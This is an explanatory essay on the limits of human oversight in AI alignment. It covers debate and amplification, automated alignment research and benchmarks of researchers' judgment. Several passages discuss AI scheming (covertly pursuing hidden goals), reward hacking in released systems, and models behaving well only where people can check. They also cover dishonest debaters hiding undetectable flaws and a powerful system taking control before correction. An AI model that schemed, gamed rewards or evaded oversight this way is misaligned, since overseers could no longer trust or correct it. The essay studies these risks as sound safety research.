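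In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from several AI assistants. Developers train a new AI system to imitate the result, then use copies of it as better assistants, and repeat. After enough rounds, the system might answer questions that no person could. But it learned from people's answers to small questions, and if people consistently get some of those wrong, later systems may make the same mistakes.

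Irving describes both methods as faster ways to evaluate a very large computation. In principle, someone could follow every branch of the tree, but this would take an enormous amount of work. Safety depends on whether the full computation would still be safe if its result were slightly different, and on whether training produces a system that behaves like that computation. Systematic bias in the people at the leaves of the tree can make the full computation unsafe, even if no one tries to speed it up.

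### What if the people are wrong?

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Benjamin Hilton and Irving wrote this problem down mathematically. They represent the human as

*H* : *X* → Δ*Y*

*H* takes a question from a set *X* and returns a probability distribution over the answers in a set *Y*, because the same person may answer differently on different days. A procedure *M* puts questions to *H* and combines the answers. Someone must defend the claim that *M*(*H*), the procedure run with real human answers, is safe.

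Random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with. If each of five people has an independent 80% chance of answering correctly, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But if a question misleads everyone in the same way, asking 500 people won't help. *M* would have to reach its conclusion through different questions, with no indication of which ones to avoid.

Hilton and Irving think this requirement is demanding. They start instead with a procedure that would be safe if people made only random mistakes, and look for a way to protect it against a limited number of systematic ones. They assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, though nobody knows which questions those are.

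Their repair lets Bob overrule the human. Bob chooses a rule *R* that marks each question 1 or 0, and can replace the human answer to any question marked 1. The only restriction is that *R* must not mark too many:

Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from μ

If Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument would survive an ε-fraction of errors.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on one person's impression that two experiments are comparable, Bob changes that answer and wins. Alice needs enough routes to the conclusion that no 100 wrong answers could block them all. Under this rule, an overseer can accept unexplained leaf judgments because the conclusion would still stand if some of them were wrong.

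This standard is so demanding that true claims can fail it. A commenter on Hilton and Irving's post gave the example of a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running. Very few possible questions are relevant to that program, so Bob could overrule all the relevant ones. In the example with 10,000 questions, a claim that depended on only 40 of them could never win, even if people had answered all 40 correctly.

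The choice of μ causes more trouble. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters don't have to ask normal questions. If Alice learns to steer half of all debates towards that 1%, the person at the leaf will be wrong about half the time. Hilton and Irving point out that developers can at least see which questions the trained debaters ask. The developers would still have to assume that people answer most of those questions correctly. A nurse with excellent judgment on an ordinary ward would have the same problem if someone else deliberately chose confusing patients.

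The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. One reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes produce better answers for comparison. Another was to raise ε until the debates stop making useful progress, then lower it a little. That would base the level of protection on what is practical for developers rather than on what is safe.

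Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down, so Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever a question reaches the human, Cliff decides whether Bob may overrule the answer. The developers restore Cliff to its saved state each time to keep its decisions consistent, and they test it on a random sample of questions to make sure it doesn't let Bob overrule too many answers. But Cliff would need to do a great deal of reasoning in advance, and Hilton and Irving aren't sure how to avoid this.

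### A flaw nobody can find

The repair deals with wrong answers at the leaves. A debate can also fail when every answer the person gives is right.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, but there was one she could not fix. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a flaw neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater could reply that a competent opponent would be able to point to it.

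The honest debater is in much the same position as the overseer who feels that a report is wrong but can't say why. If one step in a 10,000-step argument is false, a debater who picks a step at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the false one. The judge will almost certainly see a true step, correctly call it true, and reach the wrong verdict. Irving says that amplification has the same weakness and that there is still no good solution.

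Later experiments offer little reassurance. Irving thinks they have been too underpowered to detect the problem. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They conclude that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the AI models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

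### Letting results correct the judge

An overseer can accept a judgment that may be wrong if something else will reveal the mistake in time. People have often made scientific progress this way without being reliable judges of new ideas. Whether an idea solves a practical problem or predicts the result of an experiment doesn't depend on what experts thought of it beforehand. A physicist can act on a hunch that is probably wrong because the loss from a failed experiment is small compared with the gain from a successful one.

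The same applies to the overseer's suspicious report. If the overseer suspects that a four-point gain came from luck, someone can retrain the model from several random starting points and see whether the gain persists. The overseer doesn't have to explain the suspicion or prove that such suspicions are usually right.

Outcomes don't explain all progress. Philosophers get almost no help from experiments, and some scientific fields keep advancing for years without new results. But relying on colleagues' approval instead is risky. In psychology's replication crisis, many findings that had passed peer review failed to hold up when the experiments were repeated.

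The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), asks how much of alignment research has outcomes to learn from. He sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | What people can use to judge it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear measurement that improves or doesn't | Reducing a language model's errors in predicting text |
| Normal science | Experiments, testable predictions or mathematical checks | Biology, physics, mathematics and much alignment research |
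| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Philosophy, futurism and overall strategies for AI safety |

The categories depend on the tests available when someone has to judge the work, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. A forecast of the world in 2050 counts as conceptual today, even though people will be able to check it in 2050.

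Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the empirical part of alignment research. In one study he cites, researchers trained models on insecure code, and the models became misaligned in other ways. An overseer who doubted this result could train similar models on secure code and see whether they also became misaligned. Researchers can also look inside a model, alter part of it and run it again, which neuroscientists can't do nearly as freely with a brain. The experiments run at computer speed, and many need less computing power than research on making models more capable. Companies that want AI systems to do biology or physics will have to solve similar evaluation problems, so alignment researchers should benefit from their work.

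He is much less confident about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of settling such questions. Experts disagree for decades and cannot look up the answer afterwards. Safety researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good. An overseer who feels strongly about a safety strategy may therefore have spent years arguing about such questions with hardly any feedback on whether their judgments were right.

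Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Someone who cannot follow a textbook on string theory can still find out who wrote it and who reviewed it. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting an intuition are also a way of judging the process. Overseers usually know that a human colleague is trying to do good work. They may not know this about an AI system, so they have to rely more on evidence from the work itself.

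### Using the easier research to improve the harder

If AI agents could do empirical alignment research as well as the best people, Carlsmith would use them to study how to evaluate conceptual research. He suggests several experiments:

- Developers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialities then try to reach those results with the model's help, using a method such as debate.
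- Researchers put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether the same people do better with AI assistance.
- Forecasters predict what will happen in a simulated civilisation, and researchers run the simulation to find out.
- Researchers train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark. The results help them predict how it will do on problems that nobody can mark.

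These experiments would give evaluators some of the feedback that conceptual research normally lacks, but each replaces the real question with one that has a known answer. Mistakes that a philosopher plants on purpose may be easier to spot than the mistakes an AI system makes, and a simulated civilisation runs on rules its designers chose. The last experiment assumes that a model's behaviour changes gradually with difficulty. Carlsmith acknowledges that the experiment would not help if a model deliberately behaved well on the problems people could mark.

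Carlsmith does not think safety researchers need to settle all the conceptual questions first. He is cautiously optimistic that people could build trustworthy AIs to do alignment research, mainly through experiments, and then use them to work on the remaining questions. But he accepts that judging whether those AIs are safe would be partly conceptual, because someone would have to combine many kinds of evidence into one risk estimate.

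If a computer has checked a formal proof, an overseer doesn't need intuition to judge whether it is valid. But someone still has to decide whether the theorem is about the right thing. Resolution, a research organisation that Irving and others launched in June 2026, suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Its founders describe the ability to choose theorems and experiments well as tacit knowledge, which researchers acquire through long experience and close mentoring.

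Resolution plans to use theory and experiment as separate filters against false progress. If each filter lets through 10% of false results and the two fail independently, only 1% will pass both. But if the theorem and the experiment use the same mistaken definition of honesty, a false result that passes one may be almost certain to pass the other. The founders say they are not confident that automated research will work in time, partly because mistakes in work guided by research taste can be very hard to catch.

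### The questions without an answer key

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Irving consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next is safe. Agent 1 helps with research on Agent 2. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 2 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the probability is high enough, developers release Agent 2, which then helps assess Agent 3.

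Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. They argue that the plan could still fail because it depends on judgments that both people and the agents they train are likely to get wrong.

They borrow a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can recognize a bus in a picture, for example, even though they can't specify exactly what makes it one. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether, although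 they had no good evidence for it. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 eventually changed their minds.

Work with clearly checkable results often involves judgment calls. An agent that searches for ways to make a model misbehave must decide which kinds of behaviour to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret an ambiguous response. An overseer who checks only that the code ran correctly accepts all these decisions without noticing them.

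The main fuzzy task is to infer how a model will behave from indirect evidence. Researchers can't safely test a powerful AI system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they study proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, and smaller models they have trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real system.

This is a poor setting for learning intuition, on Kahneman and Klein's account. The neonatal nurses had blood tests to learn from. A safety researcher may have seen hundreds of honesty scores, but has never seen how such scores relate to the behaviour of a system much more capable than people. There may be a stable relationship, but no one has yet had the chance to learn it.

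Bowkis and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein in arguing that science corrects its mistakes less effectively in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. Kahneman and Klein were writing about the intuitions of individual experts rather than how whole fields correct themselves, but both need good feedback. Physicists believed in the aether for decades with little harm to anyone else, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to release a misaligned system before they discovered the error.

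### Ten papers and one assumption

Even if an overseer judges every piece of research correctly, the overall assessment can be badly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent is not scheming but all assume the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do.

Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the overseer starts with a 20% estimate that the agent is scheming. Each paper describes one test, which an honest agent would always pass and a scheming one would pass half the time. The agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this, so the probability that it is scheming falls to

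(0.2 × 1/1024) / (0.2 × 1/1024 + 0.8) ≈ 0.00024

or about 1 in 4,100.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming agent would pass every test. The chance of a scheming agent passing all ten is then 0.9 × 1/1024 + 0.1, or about 0.101. The probability that the agent is scheming becomes

(0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 0.025

or about 1 in 40. This is 100 times the first estimate, although the test results are exactly the same.

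Ninety more papers that relied on the same theory would leave the probability at about 2.4%, while one equally good test independent of the theory would cut it to about 1.2%. An overseer who has read 100 reassuring papers may still feel much more confident than one who has read ten, just as the army assessors were too confident after an hour at the wall.

In this example, someone has already noticed the shared assumption and estimated how likely it is to be wrong. Real overseers may not know the assumption exists. The agents that write the papers may share training and flaws, and the people who review the papers may share biases. Assumptions can also fail all at once. For example, if a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable.

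One response is to base the assessment on a few key papers, which would make the connections between them easier to see. But someone has to choose those papers, and if an agent does, the overseer has replaced a hard judgment about 100 papers with trust in the agent's judgment about which ones matter.

### Why splitting leaves hard questions behind

Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a question that might appear near the bottom of a safety assessment: how relevant is a particular experiment on a deliberately misaligned model to whether the new agent is scheming? This is much narrower than asking whether the agent is safe, but nobody can look up the answer, and experts may disagree. If the overseer gets it wrong, any assessment that relies on the experiment could be wrong too.

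The overseer could split the question again and ask whether the two models are similar in training, in size and in how they misbehave. These questions are easier, and some have factual answers. But someone still has to decide how much similarity is enough, as they did when judging whether a jar of coins was enough like a bathtub.

Combining the answers is a separate problem. In a debate, the smaller claims are supposed to imply the larger one by ordinary logic. A safety assessment combines probabilities, and the correct total depends on how they are related. If Alice and Bob debated the ten papers one at a time, Alice could honestly win every debate because each paper is sound within its scope. The overseer would make a mistake only when combining the results. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods have no satisfactory way to deal with this.

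Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful if people can judge each part more accurately than the whole. They regard it as an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

### Are the parts easier to judge?

Whether splitting an argument into parts helps depends on how much easier the parts are to judge. Suppose people judge a complete safety argument correctly 60% of the time, then split it into 20 questions and answer each correctly 95% of the time. If the conclusion depends on all 20 answers and the mistakes are independent, the chance that they get all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. They would have to answer each question correctly roughly 97.5% of the time to match their judgment of the whole.

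Supporters of debate can reply that arguments don't have to be so fragile. Hilton and Irving's repair is meant to make them sturdier by rewarding Alice for finding an argument that survives some wrong answers. An argument can do this if it has enough independent evidence, but it is unclear whether important claims about AI safety do. The example of the ten papers suggests that what looks like ten separate pieces of evidence can really be one.

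In the available evidence, delegating subtasks helped with reading comprehension but not with detecting deception. Carlsmith expects this approach to have serious limits. He doubts that people can evaluate a paper by evaluating its paragraphs, or that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however finely the work was divided. He also mentions a 2020 experiment by Ought in which splitting up programming tasks was less efficient than giving each task to one person.

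None of this shows that the parts of a safety assessment are harder than the whole, because reading comprehension questions and programming tasks are not much like questions about the relevance of an experiment. In a more direct test, researchers would take safety arguments whose conclusions they already knew to be right or wrong, give them whole to some experts and in pieces to others, and compare the final verdicts. Scoring only the judgments on individual pieces would miss mistakes in putting the pieces together.

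### Do mistakes show up in time?

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that mistakes in alignment research may do much more harm than mistakes in research on capabilities (what AI systems can do). Carlsmith notes that developers can try again if a flawed idea ruins a training run, but may not be able to if it makes a dangerous system look safe.

Irving gave an example in the interview with 80,000 Hours. Suppose that, with each new system, developers have a 20% chance of failing to make it more capable and a 20% chance of failing to make it safe. If they fail on capabilities, they notice that the system is weak and fix it. Something like this happened with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. According to Irving, a version that had trained against itself seemed superhuman until it played a person and lost badly, and the developers corrected the problem. If they fail on safety with a sufficiently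 powerful system, it may take control before they can correct anything. At that rate, the chance of getting through five generations without a safety failure would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent system would take over the world if it could. But he thinks experiments are still useful, because people can make good predictions about situations they have not yet seen. For example, before handing an acquaintance a butcher's knife, he can be quite confident that the acquaintance won't stab him with it.

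The knife comparison shows that people can predict behaviour without a direct test when they have enough experience of similar cases. People have handed knives to one another many times and know roughly how often it ends in a stabbing. They also know that most people who seem friendly without a knife remain friendly with one. No one has such experience with AI systems that have gained the power to escape human control. Irving expects behaviour to change as systems pass human ability, while Carlsmith thinks researchers could learn a lot by studying the most powerful systems themselves, as long as those systems could not take over immediately.

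The record so far partly supports both Carlsmith and Irving. Developers have repeatedly caught AI systems reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, and they caught it before it caused a catastrophe, as Carlsmith would hope. But Irving points out that reward hacking still happens in released systems, even though developers have tried hard to stop it. Finding a mistake early helps only if people can fix it and can tell a real fix from one that hides the problem.

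An overseer can often tell when a mistake in an individual judgment would be discovered. If the overseer wrongly accepts that a training method improves a model's programming, later users will probably find out, with little harm done. Wrongly trusting an honesty test to reveal scheming models may go unnoticed, because every model that passes can seem to confirm the test, including the scheming ones.

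Carlsmith suggests testing whether an oversight method leads people to the known answers on research problems that people have already solved but the AI systems have not seen. Bowkis and colleagues suggest the same test, and also propose using tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for anyone else, so that the specialist can mark the results. Failing these tests would be a strong reason not to rely on a method, but passing them would be weaker evidence in its favor, because researchers can only use problems that someone has solved or can judge, and those may be systematically easier to oversee than problems nobody has answered.

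## What tests of researchers' intuitions about AI work have found

Some judgments about AI research can be tested for accuracy, because someone has already run the experiments or timed the work. For judgments about which safety research is worth doing, researchers have mostly had to measure agreement instead, by checking whether experts choose the same option. Both kinds of test produce a percentage, but a high percentage of agreement does not show that the experts are right.

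### Guessing which idea will win

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed experts descriptions of two research ideas and asked which had worked better. For example, both might be methods of jailbreaking a language model, or getting it to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The better idea was the one that won on more benchmarks, or standard tests. Wen, Si and colleagues took the ideas from published papers, so they could look up the results.

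In one study, 25 experts in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language, judged 45 pairs of ideas. Five experts judged each pair. Most had published on the topic they were judging. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and wrote down a reason for their choice. The majority picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the rate expected from guessing.

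With only 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Wen and colleagues also report 60% accuracy when counting only the best expert on each topic, but they chose those experts by their scores on these same pairs. If five people each guessed at random on nine pairs, the highest score would be about 69% on average, so the 60% isn't evidence of skill either.

To test whether such results can be predicted at all, the researchers trained an AI model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right and 77% of a full test set of 1,585 pairs. The descriptions therefore contained useful cues that the experts missed or misused. Wen and colleagues found that people were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that did not work, much as the baseball scouts were misled by a player's build.

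The model did little better than chance before this training. It learned most when the researchers gave it only the correct answers. When they trained it to write out its reasoning first, it got only 48% right, perhaps because the reasoning it learned from was unsound. The successful version resembled an expert who can't explain a judgment, and Wen and colleagues call it a black box. They tested whether it relied on irrelevant features, for example by adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas. They found little sign of this but could not rule it out. The model also got 21 of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas right, which is encouraging, but 33 comparisons are too few to rule out luck.

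*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on a similar task matched or outperformed leading models. It also used published results in natural language processing, so it does not show whether the same cues exist in other fields.

A lack of practice may explain why the experts hadn't learned these cues. Researchers needed an average of 103 hours to carry out each of the unpublished ideas. At that rate, someone working 2,000 hours a year would test about 19 ideas a year and need more than 300 years to test 6,000. Reading papers is much faster, but a paper usually presents an idea together with its results, so readers don't have to predict the results first and don't find out when they would have been wrong.

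### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which research is worth doing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Its test gives everyone the same problem, so it covers only the last two.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each participant, human or AI, had up to 40 hours of computing time on a single H100, a specialised AI chip. Participants described an experiment in words, and a separate AI model wrote the code, ran it and reported the score. The participants then decided what to try next. Everyone used the same coding model, so programming skill did not affect the comparison.

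The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent four to 16 hours reading about their topic before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the human standard.

The measure of taste was how much computing a participant needed to reach a given score. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach that score and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed its result.

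The experts were skilled too. The best of them needed only about 7% as much computing as o1, an older model, to match its final score (a multiplier of 0.07). But this comparison uses the best attempt on each task, so it does not show how good a typical expert is.

This kind of work comes close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little random variation, so participants quickly learn whether an experiment helped. This quick feedback also means that TasteVal tests more than first impressions, since someone with mediocre hunches could still do well by abandoning the bad ones quickly.

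Jaffe and Sherburn also read transcripts of the attempts and found that the experts were better than the models at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from a different random starting point. An earlier version, Fable 5, had similar trouble with lucky variation in Epoch AI's test. This is relevant to the overseer who doubts a four-point gain, although the experts measured the variation rather than relying on intuition.

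In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the results of earlier experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the error relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61. Random variation in training and scoring would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The best models' errors were about halfway between these two figures. The results were therefore partly predictable, but Jaffe and Sherburn did not ask people to make the same predictions.

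### Taste or optimisation?

TasteVal arguably measures how quickly someone can improve a number, which is not what most people mean by taste. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify, and each has a clear measure of success, so participants never have to decide whether the problem is worth solving or whether the measure captures what matters.

The solutions were not very original either. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 final solutions from AI participants. The model classified none as having a component that was new to the research literature. Of the human solutions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined known methods, and 8% changed a known method.

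Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of the objection on four tasks in which participants knew that their work would be scored, but not how. With the measure hidden, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the weaker Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, these falls could be due to chance. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

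Even so, improving a number can require good judgment. Older models such as o1 often kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution, and the experts easily beat them by choosing better things to try. When the measure was hidden, Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5 both built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for a missing measure is a large part of real research.

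The objection is therefore correct about the result's scope. TasteVal provides evidence of skill at the kind of work Carlsmith calls "number go up", but it does not show that the same people or models could tell whether an honesty test is a good guide to how an AI system will behave when it matters.

### Misjudging one's own speed

People with years of experience at a job can still misjudge something basic about how they do it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They asked 16 programmers to list tasks they needed to do on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI tools.

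Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they thought it had reduced their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The programmers knew how long each task took but never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition, just as a manager never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. They got much better feedback on their code, because other developers usually reviewed it. They could therefore be experts on their software and still have poor intuitions about what made them faster.

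The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because it concerned tools from early 2025. METR (2026) ran a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) considers these results unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks because of this, so the trial probably missed the cases where AI helped most.

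Developers' predictions may still contain some useful information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving, compared with 6% overall. If this difference is real, the developers had some sense of which tasks AI would help with, even if they could not tell how much time it would save.

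More recent reports of large gains are hard to check. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent thought AI tools had made them three times as fast. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistake. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids self-reports by giving everyone the same task. People who used Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with an older model, Opus 4.6, reached in eight. This 1.8-fold gain compares two AI models, so it does not show whether people are right about how much faster they are with AI than without it.

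### Judging safety proposals

There is no established correct answer to which proposed safety research is best, so Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used other researchers' judgments as the standard. They asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 proposals written by an AI model.

The proposals came in groups of three, and all three proposals in a group answered the same question. Four researchers scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. Two people who chose at random would agree 50% of the time.

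| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not increase agreement. Only the judgments that researchers felt strongly about after discussion were clearly above chance, and these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues also averaged the partners' original scores, but this did not help, so the discussion seems to have added something that averaging did not.

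Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark from the strong-confidence judgments in which a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the original choice 77% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other leading models' results were not clearly different from chance.

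The scores of 77% for experts and 60% for Fable 5 measure how often each matched one researcher's preference, not how often they were right. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. Four of the proposals also appeared in ten pairs each. Without those proposals, agreement among the researchers was about 70% and Fable 5's score was 62%, a much smaller gap.

Some of Fable 5's apparent mistakes may come from judging proposals by how well they answered the original question, which judges were told not to focus on. Fable 5 chose the researcher's favourite only 31% of the time when both proposals answered the same question and it could see that question, compared with 69% when they answered different questions. The 31% figure comes from only 18 pairs, but Fable 5's explanations also suggest that it gave the question too much weight.

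### What agreement can show

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better. If two researchers disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. When they agree on a share *A* of the pairs, their average accuracy must therefore lie between

(1 − *A*) / 2 and (1 + *A*) / 2

With 53% agreement, average accuracy could be anywhere from 23.5% to 76.5%. With 68% agreement, it could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. More agreement widens the range of possible accuracy in both directions.

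To narrow the range, we need to know how the researchers' mistakes are related. If each researcher is right with probability *a* and their mistakes are independent, two researchers will agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Agreement of 68% then implies that each is right either 80% or 20% of the time, and the higher figure is more plausible for people who know the subject. But safety researchers read many of the same papers and learn from the same people, so there is little reason to expect their mistakes to be independent.

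In Wen and colleagues' study, experts agreed with each other somewhat more than they would have by chance, but their majority vote was no more accurate than chance. They agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people flipping coins. The coin-flip figure is above 50% because each person's vote helps decide the majority. A shared attraction to complicated mathematics could produce this agreement without accuracy.

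Discussion can still improve judgments. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to classify the causes of 129 disagreements from recordings of the discussions. In 17% of them, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone did not know about relevant earlier work. Correcting a misreading or learning about that work should make researchers' judgments more accurate as well as bring them closer to agreement.

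Other disagreements are harder to resolve by talking. In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed about what the results would be, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. An experiment could settle this, but in a discussion the more persuasive researcher may prevail even if they are wrong. In another 21%, they disagreed about how much weight to give a proposal's importance, practicality and originality, which no single experiment would settle.

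Filtering raises agreement differently, by removing the hard cases and leaving the ones where somebody saw a clear difference. This is sensible for building a cleaner benchmark, but the 77% is weak evidence of how researchers would do on the comparisons that Baig and colleagues left out.

### Does confidence mean something after all?

In TASTE, strong confidence after discussion went with more agreement. Does this contradict Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence?

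Before discussion, researchers who felt strongly agreed with others only slightly more often than those whose confidence was weak (59% versus 56% of the time). A larger gap appeared only after they had defended their views to someone else and had a chance to correct misreadings. A feeling that remains after such a discussion may be more informative than a first impression.

The evidence is limited, though, because the 68% comes from only 58 preferences. One researcher supplied 30 of them, and three of the ten researchers supplied none. The strong-confidence preferences of the researcher who supplied 30 matched those of other researchers 62% of the time.

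Even a much larger study of this kind would show only that confidence predicts agreement, so the original warning against treating confidence as a sign of accuracy would still apply. Two researchers who have learned similar stories about what makes safety work good will both find the same proposal obviously good, just as Kahneman and his colleague felt sure about the same soldiers at the wall.

Confidence is therefore somewhat informative. An overseer who feels sure of a judgment after discussing it has some reason to expect another safety researcher to agree, which could help in deciding when to seek a second opinion. To learn whether confident judgments are also better, researchers would have to carry out the proposals and see whether the ones people felt sure about produced more useful results.

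Experts' opinions of research ideas can change once the ideas are carried out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes earlier work in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from human researchers. The models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

### Choosing the question

Kanke gave six AI models recent research papers and let them decide what to investigate, whereas in TasteVal someone else has already chosen the problem. The models proposed 415 small experiments, predicted whether each result would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other AI models then tried to run every experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones.

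This allows the predictions to be checked against actual results, although whether a result counts as a success depends on the threshold. For one paper, four versions of the same experiment all supported the hypothesis. Three counted as successes because the models had set the threshold at five percentage points, while the fourth counted as a failure because its threshold was eight.

To judge whether an experiment was worth running, Kanke relied on the opinions of three AI auditors. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than choosing whichever experiment the model had written down first. On one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of the paper's argument. This agreement may show that the check was a good idea, or only that similar models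 produce similar ideas.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged AI models' research proposals by how closely they matched human researchers' choices. They gave the models papers published up to the end of 2025 and compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026. They defined the human level as how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that level for the papers they cited and 18% for their ideas. The models often chose similar problems to the human researchers but seldom came up with the same concrete methods.

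A field's publications show what its researchers thought was worth doing, but they may have missed better options. In the nineteenth century, a similar test would have rewarded proposals to study the luminiferous aether. Zhong and colleagues partly address this by asking experts to compare AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the AI proposals lower, especially on chances of success, and rated those whose ideas matched no human paper lowest. But these ratings are also opinions about research that nobody has carried out.

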